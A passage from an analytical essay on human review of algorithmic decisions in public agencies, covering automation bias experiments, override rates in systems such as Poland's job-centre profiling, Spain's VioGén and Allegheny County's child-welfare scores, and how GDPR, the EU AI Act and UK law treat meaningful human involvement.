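*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) measured how often 2,784 people recruited online rejected right and wrong suggestions. Each person checked ten figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. Participants believed that an AI had extracted the figures, but the researchers had chosen them by hand, copying mistakes that real systems make. The researchers used the first three figures to influence people's opinion of the AI and scored the other seven, four of which were wrong.

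Half of the participants only had to say whether a figure was right. The others also had to enter the correct value if they called it wrong. That extra work made them reject fewer figures, so they accepted more of the wrong ones. The paper's abstract stresses the wrong figures they accepted, but they also accepted more of the right ones. They were correct 68 per cent of the time, compared with 66 per cent for the first group, and this small difference disappeared once the researchers took people's characteristics into account.

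The extra work thus made people less likely to reject figures, but had little effect on how well they could tell right from wrong. Whether that is harmful depends on how often the system is right. In this experiment most of the scored figures were wrong, so rejecting all seven would have scored 57 per cent and accepting them all only 43. With a system that is right 90 per cent of the time, a little extra work might reduce the total number of errors, because people would reject fewer right answers. But they would also accept more of the wrong answers, which a reviewer is there to stop.

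The same problem affects another of the study's main findings. People with a negative attitude to AI did better than people with a positive one because they accepted fewer wrong figures. They also rejected more right ones, but this had little effect on their overall performance because only three of the seven figures were right. Sceptics might lose their advantage with a more accurate system. Attitudes were not randomly assigned, and fewer than half of the participants had answered the questions about them, so other differences between people could also explain part of the result.

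The experiment had no group that read the tables without suggestions, so it can show that one way of reviewing leads to more acceptance than another, but not how many mistakes the suggestions caused.

### People who don't trust the software enough

Some people have the opposite problem and ignore advice that would help them. Beck and colleagues cite a 2015 paper by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey, which found that people turn against an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even when it performs better than humans overall. This is called algorithm aversion. For example, an official might reject this year's plan just because last year's put a clinic on the wrong side of a river, even though the software makes fewer mistakes than she would.

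In the override arithmetic, aversion raises both r and f. Officials override more wrong advice but also more right advice, and overriding right advice matters more when the software is good. A ministry that warns its officials about automation bias could make them averse to the software's advice.

Beck and colleagues did not find such aversion. People responded to later suggestions in much the same way whether their first three had all been wrong or all been right. Participants apparently had to notice the early mistakes themselves, so this is a weaker test of aversion than showing them that an algorithm has failed.

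*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) suggests that the type of task and the level of automation help to indicate whether people will mostly trust an algorithm too much or too little. But the same group of people can do both. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviews experiments in which people discounted accurate predictions and relied on inaccurate ones. They trusted the algorithm in the wrong cases, and making them more sceptical in general would not have fixed that.

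People may also follow advice more readily when it matches a stereotype, which Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc call selective adherence. Their paper *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023) reports experiments in the Netherlands that tested for this using predictions about individuals. One group of participants did follow advice more when it fitted a stereotype, whether it came from an algorithm or a human expert, but a later group of civil servants did not. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that a recent scandal over childcare benefits had made officials more alert to discrimination. They also found no sign that people followed an algorithm more than they followed a human expert, so some of what looks like automation bias may be ordinary deference to advice.

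Selective adherence is easy to miss in totals. Suppose software recommends refusing benefits to 100 people from a minority and 100 from the majority, and 20 recommendations in each group are wrong. An official overrides 2 of the wrong recommendations for the minority and 18 for the majority. Overall, she corrected half of the mistakes and overrode no correct recommendations, but nearly all the corrections helped the majority. Green notes that people have shown racial bias in how they use algorithmic advice, so human review can add unfairness that the software did not have.

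### What makes the bias stronger or weaker

Time pressure seems to make people rely on advice more, though the evidence is mixed. Rosbach and colleagues gave the pathologists a ten-second countdown for half of the images in each round. The pathologists gave up a correct judgement 19 times with the countdown and 19 times without it, but the average weight they gave the AI's figure rose from 0.48 to 0.54 under the countdown. When they gave up a correct judgement, their estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it, though each average comes from only 19 cases. Rosbach and colleagues note that a countdown differs from ordinary pressure at work, which comes from having too many cases. They also cite research in which people relied on automation less when time was short.

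The effort of disagreeing matters as well as the effort of checking. An official who already doubts East and South may still approve the plan if rejecting it means drawing up a replacement and defending it in writing. Beck and colleagues suggest having one person judge whether a suggestion is wrong and another correct it. They didn't test this arrangement, but it would at least let the first person say no without creating more work for herself.

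Expertise reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists eight studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The four all had experts doing tasks that resembled their work, whereas many of the eight used online workers with no stake in the answer. This count ignores the size and quality of the studies, but the pathology results also suggest that expertise helps. More experienced pathologists gave the AI's figure less weight, as did those who had been more confident in their unaided estimates. But people who felt surer of their answers while using the AI tended to rely on it more.

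Whether people catch an error also depends on the knowledge needed to spot it. Beck and colleagues' participants caught 82 per cent of the figures with spelling mistakes, such as two confused digits, and about 77 per cent of those copied from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31 per cent of the mistakes that they could spot only by understanding the reporting rules. For one company, the suggestion was right but looked wrong to anyone who didn't know a technical distinction, and only 21 per cent of people accepted it. A clinic official without medical or engineering training might catch a total that doesn't add up, but miss an unrealistic staffing figure and reject a sound estimate because it looks odd.

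That may be why a bonus made no difference in the same experiment. Half of the participants could earn 75 pence if they were among the most accurate 10 per cent, but they did no better than the rest. The bonus may have been too small or may have seemed out of reach. Participants may also have been trying already, without knowing enough to do better. A larger reward did reduce overreliance in the maze studies by Vasconcelos and colleagues, where anyone could check the answer by following a line to the exit.

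Accountability, the expectation of having to explain oneself to somebody, is a different kind of incentive. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which it reduced automation bias, and think this matters for judges and other officials whose decisions are visible to the public. But adding a second person doesn't necessarily make anyone feel accountable. In Skitka's second experiment, pairs of students missed as many unannounced events and followed as many wrong instructions as students working alone, even though both members of each pair knew they were responsible for monitoring. The second student also had arithmetic problems to solve, much as a second official might have other files to work on. A ministry that requires two signatures on the clinic plan may therefore find that both officials check it only briefly, between other tasks.

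## What reviewers in public agencies have done

A public agency's records usually show only how often staff departed from the software, because the agency seldom knows which recommendations were wrong. In an experiment, researchers can plant a wrong recommendation and count the people who reject it. Most published figures come from systems that score individuals, and agencies that use optimised plans have released much less.

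### Poland's job centres

From 2014 to 2019, software in Poland's job centres sorted unemployed people into three profiles according to their "employment potential". It assessed individuals rather than optimising a plan. Roughly a third of the unemployed were in the third profile, which excluded them from almost all regular programmes.

Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, describe how the software took the answers to eight of its 24 questions, such as age and education, from existing records. A counsellor asked the rest in an interview and ticked the closest answers on a list that the unemployed person couldn't see. Each answer earned points, which determined the profile. The counsellor could then change the profile. The ministry refused to publish the scoring rules until a court ruled against it in 2016.

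According to the ministry, counsellors changed 0.58 per cent of profiles, although 49.3 per cent of counsellors had changed at least one. These figures are compatible because the average counsellor was responsible for 234 people in 2014, and 0.58 per cent of 234 is between one and two. In later counts, the share of profiles changed was higher but stayed below 4 per cent.

To change a profile, a counsellor had to type a justification. The software displayed a warning that it recorded every change, and the ministry could then inspect the changes. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that staff lacked time and feared trouble with their supervisors if somebody later questioned a decision. In 2015, 69 per cent of interviews lasted at most four minutes, so a justification that took five minutes to write would have more than doubled their length.

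Counsellors influenced the results in ways that the count of changes doesn't include. Homelessness was not among the 22 possible answers to a question about what made it difficult for the person to take up work, so some counsellors ticked "too much competition" or "health restrictions" instead. Some made sure that a homeless person ended up in the third profile, whatever the scoring. If a counsellor chose answers with a particular profile in mind, the log would show that she agreed with the software. The low rate of changes therefore understates how much the staff decided. But this influence was hardly oversight, since the unemployed person could neither see the ticked answers nor appeal against the profile through the job centre.

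There is good evidence that counsellors should have resisted the software more. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021) found in *Are the algorithms misleading?* that its data were unreliable, its designers had misapplied a psychometric model, and they had fitted the formula to assumptions made in advance. The ministry had wanted about 60 per cent of people in the middle profile and 20 per cent in each of the other two. The profiles that counsellors accepted therefore reflected a quota as well as an assessment of the person.

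Staff were also critical of the system. AlgorithmWatch cites an official evaluation in which 44 per cent of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80 per cent wanted it changed. Poland's Supreme Audit Office found it ineffective and potentially discriminatory. High agreement with the software evidently didn't mean that staff trusted it. *How Context Matters*, a study of the same system, argues that policy, organisation, professional norms and technology shape what staff do, as well as the cognitive limits that earlier research had concentrated on. The ministry's figures don't show whether the few people whose profiles were changed found work more often.

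### Police and prison staff in Spain

VioGén, which Spain's Interior Ministry runs, predicts whether a woman who has reported violence by a partner or former partner will be attacked again. A police officer fills in a questionnaire, and the software assigns a risk level. This level determines the woman's protection, which ranges from occasional discreet checks to an alarm button. Officers can raise the level but not lower it, according to Martinez, Garcia and colleagues. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* reports that the psychologist in charge declined to disclose the exact formula.

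The best-known figure is that officers keep the risk level assigned by the VioGén software in 95 per cent of cases. *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by Eticas, a Spanish organisation that audits algorithms, takes this figure from a 2014 study. Eticas concludes that officers treat the level as more than a recommendation. At one point the audit gives the figure as 95 per cent of officers rather than of cases, and these measures can differ widely. In Poland, counsellors left more than 99 per cent of profiles unchanged, yet half of the counsellors had changed at least one.

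The figure is also out of date, because Ministerio del Interior's *Instrucción 1/2025, de la Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad* (2025) introduced a new assessment protocol, and officers may behave differently under it.

When officers depart from the software, they don't necessarily improve on it. Del Pozo Pérez (2023) describes a 2020 ruling in which a national court, the Audiencia Nacional, found against the Interior Ministry because the Civil Guard had given a woman inadequate protection. The algorithm had rated her risk as "low", but the officers recorded it as "not appreciated", the bottom level, without making further inquiries that might have improved their judgement. It isn't clear how they could do this if officers can only raise the level, though the rules may have been different at the time. One case is also weak evidence about overrides in general.

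Outsiders can't tell whether the other departures helped. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024) reports that the government has not released comprehensive data on VioGén's effectiveness and has refused an outside audit. Even complete records would be hard to interpret. If nobody attacks a woman after an officer raises her risk level and she gets more protection, the protection may have saved her, or she may never have been in danger.

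Catalonia's prisons use RisCanvi, another predictive tool, to estimate prisoners' risk of reoffending and of other dangerous behaviour (Martínez Garay, 2025, *Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España*). Staff make the final decision, but AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* reports that their assessment seems to match the algorithm's in the great majority of cases, though there is no published rate.

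Auditors disagree about whether staff should follow the RisCanvi algorithm. Eticas' *Automating (In)Justice* concluded that RisCanvi was neither reliable nor fair enough, and that professionals who use it often don't fully understand how it works. Eticas relied on interviews and public data, whereas Dribia, a Spanish audit firm, had access to the Catalan Justice Department's data for 2015 to 2020. Dribia found no "serious discriminatory biases" by age, gender or nationality, although the algorithm failed to detect that prisoners under 30 who had been violent in prison were likely to reoffend (Euronews, 2024). The psychologist Antonio Andrés Pueyo objected that Eticas had used data from 2015 and that the algorithm had changed substantially since then. The Justice Department told Ara, a Catalan newspaper, that its external audit had found a "robust predictive capacity".

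Agreeing with RisCanvi might be harmless if the tool is as good as the computer scientist Carlos Castillo, who has studied it, describes in ICREA's *Carlos Castillo Ocaranza*: about as accurate as human experts and usually more lenient. *A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment* (Portela, Castillo and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which people predicted whether released prisoners would return to prison, with help from a machine-learning version of RisCanvi. The 2022 preprint reports that this help made predictions more accurate for every group of participants, including professionals who use the real tool. That suggests the advice is useful, but participants in an experiment don't have to defend their decisions to superiors.

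An official can also agree with a rating without acting on it. Eticas' *RisCanvi, an algorithm to predict whether a prisoner will commit a violent offence* discusses a study that included 410 prisoners whom RisCanvi had fully assessed and who received temporary release in 2010. Of those with a medium or high rating for violence, 42.7 per cent did not reoffend while they were out. Since all of them had been released, it seems that such a rating didn't always keep someone in prison. A record that compares only the two risk ratings would not show the decision to release them.

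### Reading an override rate

Suppose a system like VioGén rates 1,000 cases, 900 of them correctly, 50 too low and 50 too high. Officers can raise a level, but nobody can lower one. One officer raises exactly the 50 that are too low, and so corrects every error the rules allow. Another raises 50 at random, which does almost nothing useful because only two or three of them were too low. Both officers leave the software's level unaltered in 95 per cent of cases.

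A low override rate doesn't by itself show that officers review cases poorly, but it becomes suspicious when other evidence also suggests poor review. In Poland, that evidence includes four-minute interviews, a faulty formula and staff who called the system useless. In Spain, Eticas cites a suggestion that officers question VioGén less when their workload rises. If so, some of their agreement with the system has little to do with the merits of each case.

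The override calculation requires separate override rates for right and wrong recommendations. The Polish and Spanish figures don't include these, but a software fault in Pennsylvania made it possible to compare the two rates.

### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

When someone in Allegheny County reports suspected child abuse or neglect, a call worker decides whether the agency should investigate. Since 2016, software has given the worker a risk score from 1 to 20, based mainly on the predicted chance that the authorities will remove the child from home within two years. Investigation is the default for the highest scores, and a worker who disagrees needs a supervisor's approval. The score comes without an explanation, but the worker has also heard the caller's account and can look up the family's records.

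For a time, a software fault miscalculated some of the tool's inputs, so workers saw wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova later worked out the correct scores. They found that workers paid attention to the tool in general, because their decisions changed after it was introduced. But workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required approval.

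This is probably the best field evidence that reviewers can catch mistakes. They had no explanation, but they could catch the mistakes because they had other information about the same family. For instance, if the software wrongly treated a parent as having no history with the agency, the worker might have that history on her screen.

The study compares decisions with the corrected scores, so it doesn't establish that more children were safe. A prediction can also be wrong when its inputs are correct. Workers may be good at noticing errors in the software's data and still be poor at judging what the correct facts mean for a child.

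*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) looked at four years of decisions in the same county. If the agency had followed the algorithm alone, the gap between the shares of Black and white children it investigated would have been 20 per cent. With the workers' decisions, it was 9 per cent. In interviews, workers said they looked at the whole situation and allowed for what the algorithm left out. The 20 per cent figure is hypothetical, because the county never let the algorithm decide alone, and a smaller gap doesn't by itself mean that the right children were investigated.

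*Better Together?*, by Grimon and Mills, reports a randomised trial of how access to an algorithm's risk scores affected outcomes for children. Teams of social workers in the United States discussed reports of possible maltreatment and could see the scores for a randomly selected subset of them. Access to the scores reduced hospital admissions for child injuries by roughly 30 per cent and narrowed racial differences in contact with the agency.

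Surprisingly, the teams achieved this without following the scores more closely. The notes of their discussions suggest that, when they had a score, they gave more of their attention to details of the report that the score didn't cover. That would be a good division of labour, but an override rate wouldn't show it and might even make the teams look as if they had ignored the tool. The size of the effect is uncertain because serious injuries are rare, and a trial in one setting can't show that teams elsewhere would use the scores so well.

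### Judges who go their own way

Courts provide more evidence on prediction, and judges are unusually free to disagree with the software. *Experimental evaluation of algorithm-assisted human decision-making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. The software predicted whether an arrested person would miss a court date or commit a new crime before trial, and recommended conditions of release. A judge saw this advice in about half of the cases. Overall, the advice made little difference to the judge's decisions or to how the arrested people behaved.

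A later analysis of the trial, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, by Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, found that the advice did not significantly improve the accuracy of decisions about cash bail. But automatically following the recommendations would generally have produced worse decisions than leaving the judge to decide, with or without the advice, so the judge's departures from the recommendations had some value.

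Judges differ in how well they override algorithms. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines bail decisions in a large American city, where cases were assigned more or less at random, so the judges could be compared. About 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than chance. The other 10 per cent did better than the algorithm, seemingly because they used relevant information that it lacked. The majority may have overreacted to striking details. An agency that looked only at its average might forbid overrides and lose the good ones.

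Overrides can also be unfair. Kentucky made release without cash bail the default for defendants with low or moderate risk scores, but let judges depart from it. *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (Albright, 2019) found that, among defendants with moderate scores, judges departed from the default more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants, a difference that a statewide override rate would not have revealed.

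In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac studied sentencing in Virginia, where courts used risk scores to identify people convicted of non-violent offences who could safely stay out of prison. The scores influenced sentences, but introducing them did not detectably reduce imprisonment or reoffending. One reason is that judges were often lenient towards young defendants, even though youth considerably raises the risk score.

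That leniency may be a deliberate choice rather than an error. Young people reoffend more often, but many judges also consider them less to blame. A judge who gives a lenient sentence to a 19-year-old with a high risk score may fully accept the prediction but reject the idea that risk alone should determine the sentence. If so, her override reflects a different view of what sentencing is for, and data on reoffending can show its consequences but not whether she was right.

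### Refugee families and donated livers

The refugee agency HIAS has used an optimisation system called Annie MOORE since 2018 to decide where in the United States newly arrived families should live. *Placement Optimization in Refugee Resettlement* (Ahani, Andersson and colleagues, 2021) describes the system. The software predicts how likely refugees are to find work soon after arrival in each place. An integer program then searches for the set of placements with the highest total predicted employment, subject to capacity limits and to needs such as language support.

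Staff can move a family, lock a placement and have the software optimise the others. The display shows the model's estimate of how good each match is, which helps staff see how much a change would worsen the matches, but it doesn't explain why a family's prospects are better in one town than another.

That display could mislead someone who looked at one family at a time. Suppose two towns each have one place, and the software predicts these chances of employment:

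| | Town 1 | Town 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Family A | 60% | 50% |
| Family B | 50% | 10% |

The software sends A to Town 2 and B to Town 1, for a total of 100 points. A reviewer who sees only A's file might move the family to Town 1, where its chances are 10 points better. B would then have to go to Town 2, where its chances are 40 points worse. A reviewer of a risk score can change one case without affecting the others, but here moving one family also moves another. It is unclear whether to count that as one override or two.

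In tests on past data, Annie MOORE improved predicted employment by 22 to 38 per cent. GeoMatch, from Stanford's Immigration Policy Lab and its partners, works on a similar principle and also leaves the final decision to placement officers. Bansak, Ferwerda and colleagues (2018), in *Improving refugee integration through data-driven algorithmic assignment*, estimated gains of roughly 40 to 70 per cent from historical data in the United States and Switzerland. Both results are estimates of what would have happened if agencies had adopted the software's placements. They don't measure how often officers change a placement, or whether families do better after a change. An officer who knows that a family's cousins live in Town 1 may well be right to move the family there, and a model of employment wouldn't measure the benefit.

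The United Kingdom's scheme for donated livers gives staff less discretion. Since 2018, NHS Blood and Transplant has offered many livers to a named patient, usually the one with the highest "transplant benefit score". This score is the difference between how long the patient is predicted to live over the next five years with the transplant and without it. The predictions use 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor. The scheme optimises in a very simple way, allocating one liver at a time based on these predictions.

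The patient's doctors can decline the liver, but they can't pass it to another of their patients who they think needs it more. Before 2018, they often could, because the service offered livers to transplant centres. Refusals are also weak evidence of what doctors think of the algorithm, because a surgeon who declines usually has doubts about that liver for that patient, not about the order of the list.

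Publishing the formula didn't make its effects obvious. Suppose a patient of 30 would live for one year without a transplant and forty years with one, while a patient of 65 would live for one year without and six with. Over a five-year period, each gains four years. *Effect of recipient age on prioritisation for liver transplantation in the UK* (Attia and colleagues, 2023) found that the scheme gave older patients priority over younger ones. A doctor who reviewed one offer at a time could have found every score correct and still missed this, because it shows up only in a comparison of many patients. It's also a problem with the objective, like the choice of weights for the four districts, so it can't be fixed by changing the decision about a single liver.

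### Reasons only for saying no

The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases, or IPIC, to recommend which cases officials should deal with and what they should do next. Privacy International, a campaign group, obtained documents about it after a long freedom of information dispute. The *Guardian* reported in November 2024 that officials who rejected a recommendation had to write an explanation and tick boxes to indicate the reasons, while those who agreed only had to click "accept".

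Campaigners feared that IPIC would lead officials to rubber-stamp recommendations that could affect people's lives. The department replied that IPIC is a rules-based workflow tool that makes no decisions, and that a caseworker reviews every recommendation on the merits of the case. By that description, IPIC neither predicts risk statistically nor optimises a plan. The department described what caseworkers are supposed to do, but not how much time they spend on reviews or how often they disagree with the recommendations. The documents also don't show that officials accepted bad recommendations.

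Still, officials who have to write up only their rejections have an incentive to accept recommendations. Suppose an official has 40 recommendations to get through in a day, and each rejection takes ten minutes to write up. If she rejects six, she spends an hour writing, whereas accepting all 40 requires no writing and leaves no reasons for anyone to criticise.

There is a case for asking officials to give written reasons when they depart from a recommendation. The Kentucky figures show that discretion can hide discrimination, and written reasons give an auditor something to examine. The same argument applies when officials accept a recommendation. Approving a wrong one can harm someone just as badly, and if reasons are required only for departures, the file contains no record of whether the official considered the recommendation.

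Poland had much the same rule, and counsellors had to justify a profile only if they changed it. This unequal burden probably contributed to the low rate of changes there, but neither Poland nor the Home Office seems to have tested this by varying the rule.

### Explanations in live use

There is very little evidence on how explanations affect real decisions in public agencies. The trials in child protection and in the Wisconsin court varied whether people saw a score, but did not compare a score alone with a score and an explanation. The refugee tools give staff some information about each match, but the published tests measure predicted employment, so they can't show whether that information helps staff catch a bad placement. The MIT Solve experiment did vary whether evaluators saw written reasons, but it involved a competition for social innovations, not a public agency's decisions.

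An agency could run the missing comparison by attaching explanations to a random half of its recommendations and having a separate team thoroughly check a sample from each half. But mistakes may be rare. If 5 per cent of recommendations are wrong, the agency needs 4,000 recommendations to get 100 wrong ones in each half. An agency that places refugee families every week might eventually make that many, but a ministry that draws up one clinic plan a year will never have enough.

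## What the law asks of human review, and which measures improve it

European and British laws already give people rights against decisions that no human makes, and one of these laws describes what a reviewer must be able to do. But lawmakers mostly had decisions about one person in mind, such as a refused loan, so the rules largely don't cover a plan that divides money between districts.

### Decisions that no human makes

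The European Union's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the person can at least ask for a human to intervene, give their own view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain suitable safeguards.

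The word "solely" could let an organisation avoid the rule easily by employing somebody to press a button. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) made this harder in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency (C-634/21). A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. The agency gave the woman her score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also said that the lenders made the actual decisions.

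According to the CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that banks refused the loan in almost all cases when the score was low. The CJEU also wanted to avoid a gap in people's rights. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA, which calculates the score, would not have to explain its logic to the customer, and the bank generally could not explain it because it doesn't know it.

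Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the ruling rests on a factual finding about how banks use the score, so whether software has made a decision can depend on what staff do with its output. The court set no percentage for how often staff must follow the score. This test is sensible, but it has the same weakness as an override rate, because near-total agreement doesn't show whether anyone looked at the files.

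### What people can find out

The GDPR also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. The same court interpreted this phrase in February 2025, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract for 10 euros a month because an automated check found her credit too poor. The court held that she could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. It might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

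The explanation must be faithful because it has to cover what was "actually applied". A ministry would fail this test if it justified its plan by citing a reserve that played no part in the choice.

Optimisation makes such a right harder to satisfy. Suppose a European agency places the two refugee families from the earlier example. The software sends Family A to Town 2, where its chance of work is 50 per cent, because moving it to Town 1 would lower Family B's chance by 40 points. The agency could truthfully tell Family A that it would have got Town 1 if its predicted chance there had been above 90 per cent, but that threshold reveals how much worse Family B's prospects are in one town than in the other. Under the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, an organisation that thinks an answer would expose other people's data or a trade secret must give the information to a regulator or court, which weighs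 the interests on both sides, so Family A may not get the full answer.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds another right to an explanation. It covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of certain "high-risk" AI systems, so it can apply even when a human makes the decision. The person affected can demand a clear account of the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken". The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

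The right also applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. Górski concludes that it doesn't help people who are refused credit, because the Consumer Credit Directive gives them their own right to an explanation.

### What reviewers must be able to do

Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

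This comes close to meaningful oversight, but neither article requires evidence that reviewers catch mistakes. Awareness of automation bias is also a weak remedy. In Skitka's second experiment, students who had learned about it still missed as many unannounced events as the others.

The duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. An amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act itself, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices (*National Law Review*, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). Article 86 is in a different chapter from these duties but depends on the same list of uses, so it is unclear how much anyone can use it before December 2027.

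The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the United Kingdom's version of Article 22, and the new rules have been in force since February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, which is the automated evaluation of a person. The Act doesn't define "meaningful" further, though ministers can make regulations about it.

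British organisations now have more freedom to automate significant decisions, except those that use sensitive data such as health records. They must tell people when they have made a significant decision by automated means, and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The test of meaningful involvement determines whether a decision counts as automated, and so whether these safeguards apply, but it doesn't require an agency to have a capable reviewer.

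| Rule | Explanation | Justification | Capable reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling | Only through the linked right to information | No | A human who can intervene, usually after the decision |
| GDPR Article 15 and the Dun & Bradstreet ruling | Yes, and it must be faithful | No | No |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Enough for the reviewer to interpret the output | No | Yes, from December 2027 at the earliest |
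| AI Act, Article 86 | Yes | Perhaps in part, through the "main elements" of the decision | No |
| UK Act of 2025 | Information about the decision | No | A test of which safeguards apply, and human intervention on request |

None of these rules clearly demands a justification, although other laws often require public bodies to give reasons for their decisions.

### The clinic plan falls through the gaps

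The GDPR and its British counterpart don't give a resident of North a right to an explanation of the clinic plan, because the program contains the number of people in each district, not data about identifiable people, and the ministry hasn't made a decision about her in particular.

The AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes software that assigns pupils to schools or assesses whether individuals qualify for public benefits, but not software that chooses where to build clinics or how to route buses. A conventional optimiser may not count as AI under the Act. The European Commission's non-binding guidelines of February 2025 exclude some software that speeds up or approximates established optimisation methods. A machine-learning model that predicts how many people South would reach might count as AI, while the program that uses the prediction might not.

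Optimised plans for refugee placement, nurses' rosters and organ allocation give each person an individual result based on their own data, so the GDPR can apply if nobody meaningfully reviews the results. Lawyers could argue about whether an unpopular shift affects a nurse "significantly". The ministry's plan for clinics, however, could affect many thousands of people without giving any of them the GDPR's rights on automated decisions.

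### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Extending the rules to group plans would be a poor remedy if human review doesn't work. Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and found two flaws. People are unable to perform the oversight that the policies require, and the policies therefore legitimise faulty or controversial algorithms by making it look as if somebody is guarding against harm.

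Green thinks that oversight rules help both agencies and suppliers avoid accountability. Suppose the ministry is considering software that gets 10 plans in 100 wrong. If nobody reviewed the plans, the minister would have to ask whether the software was fit to use. If an official reviews them, the ministry can say that she will catch the mistakes. But if she catches one in five, 8 wrong plans still go through. The supplier can then say that the final decision wasn't its own, and the ministry can blame the official.

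He proposes institutional oversight instead, which has two stages. An agency must first justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and provide empirical evidence that the human review it proposes works. The public must then review and approve this justification through a democratic process before the agency can adopt the system.

The case for requiring evidence in advance seems very strong, since the usual practice is to assume that review works until a scandal shows otherwise. But the claim that people can't review recommendations effectively is too general. Call workers in Allegheny County were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, and the randomised trial by Grimon and Mills found fewer child injuries when teams could see a score. Under Green's scheme, an agency could submit such results as its evidence.

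A ministry that produces one clinic plan a year would struggle to gather its own evidence and would have to use evidence from agencies whose work is only roughly similar. Public approval can also legitimise a bad plan. For example, Boston's school committee voted unanimously for changes that parents rejected within weeks.

### A defence of explanations based on results

Several philosophers see less need for explanations than the law does. Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma, Alex London, and Maya Krishnan have argued, in different ways, that a sufficiently reliable system doesn't have to be explainable. London gives the example of medicine, where doctors have long used effective treatments without knowing why they work. Patients are worse off with an explainable system if it is less accurate and misses more diseases.

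Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, accepts for the sake of argument that results are what matter, and defends explanations on that basis. A system's accuracy can differ from the accuracy of the decisions people make with it. He cites a 2022 experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates with AI advice. Recruiters whose AI was 85 per cent accurate did worse than those whose AI was 75 per cent accurate, apparently because they made less effort. Mistakes also need correcting afterwards, and someone who accepts the facts in her file but disputes the reasoning can't make her case until she knows what the reasoning was.

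Buijsman concedes that common explanation methods have done little to improve people's decisions in experiments. He notes that they also failed to help people predict what the AI would do, and infers that they didn't produce understanding. He concludes that we can learn little from the experiments about what real understanding would achieve. That may be right, but it makes his claim hard to test, because one could always say that an unsuccessful explanation wasn't a proper one.

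Some evidence is positive, including the maze studies and a 2024 experiment by Nicolas Spatola in which people solved reasoning puzzles with a chatbot's help. Those who saw only the chatbot's answers relied on it more than those who also saw explanations, and kept relying on it after it became less accurate.

Buijsman's practical advice is to separate the AI's output from the final decision. In one of his examples, a health insurer's software pays out claims that score above a threshold, and an employee assesses the rest without AI advice. In another, software suggests which tests would settle whether a patient has sepsis, and the doctor makes the diagnosis from the results. The employee can then explain a refusal, and the doctor a diagnosis, without explaining the software. Like Green, Buijsman distrusts arrangements in which software recommends a decision and a person checks it.

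The insurer's arrangement wouldn't suit the clinics. Paying one claim doesn't stop the insurer from paying another, but under a fixed budget, building a clinic in one district means another district goes without. The ministry could reverse the roles, so that the official proposes a plan and the software checks it. If she proposes North and East, the software reports that the plan is within budget and reaches 86 people, at most 9 fewer than the best possible plan. She can then decide whether to ask for a better one. Nobody seems to have compared this with the usual arrangement. With thirty sites, she might also need a simple rule to draw up her proposal.

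### Four conditions for a useful reviewer

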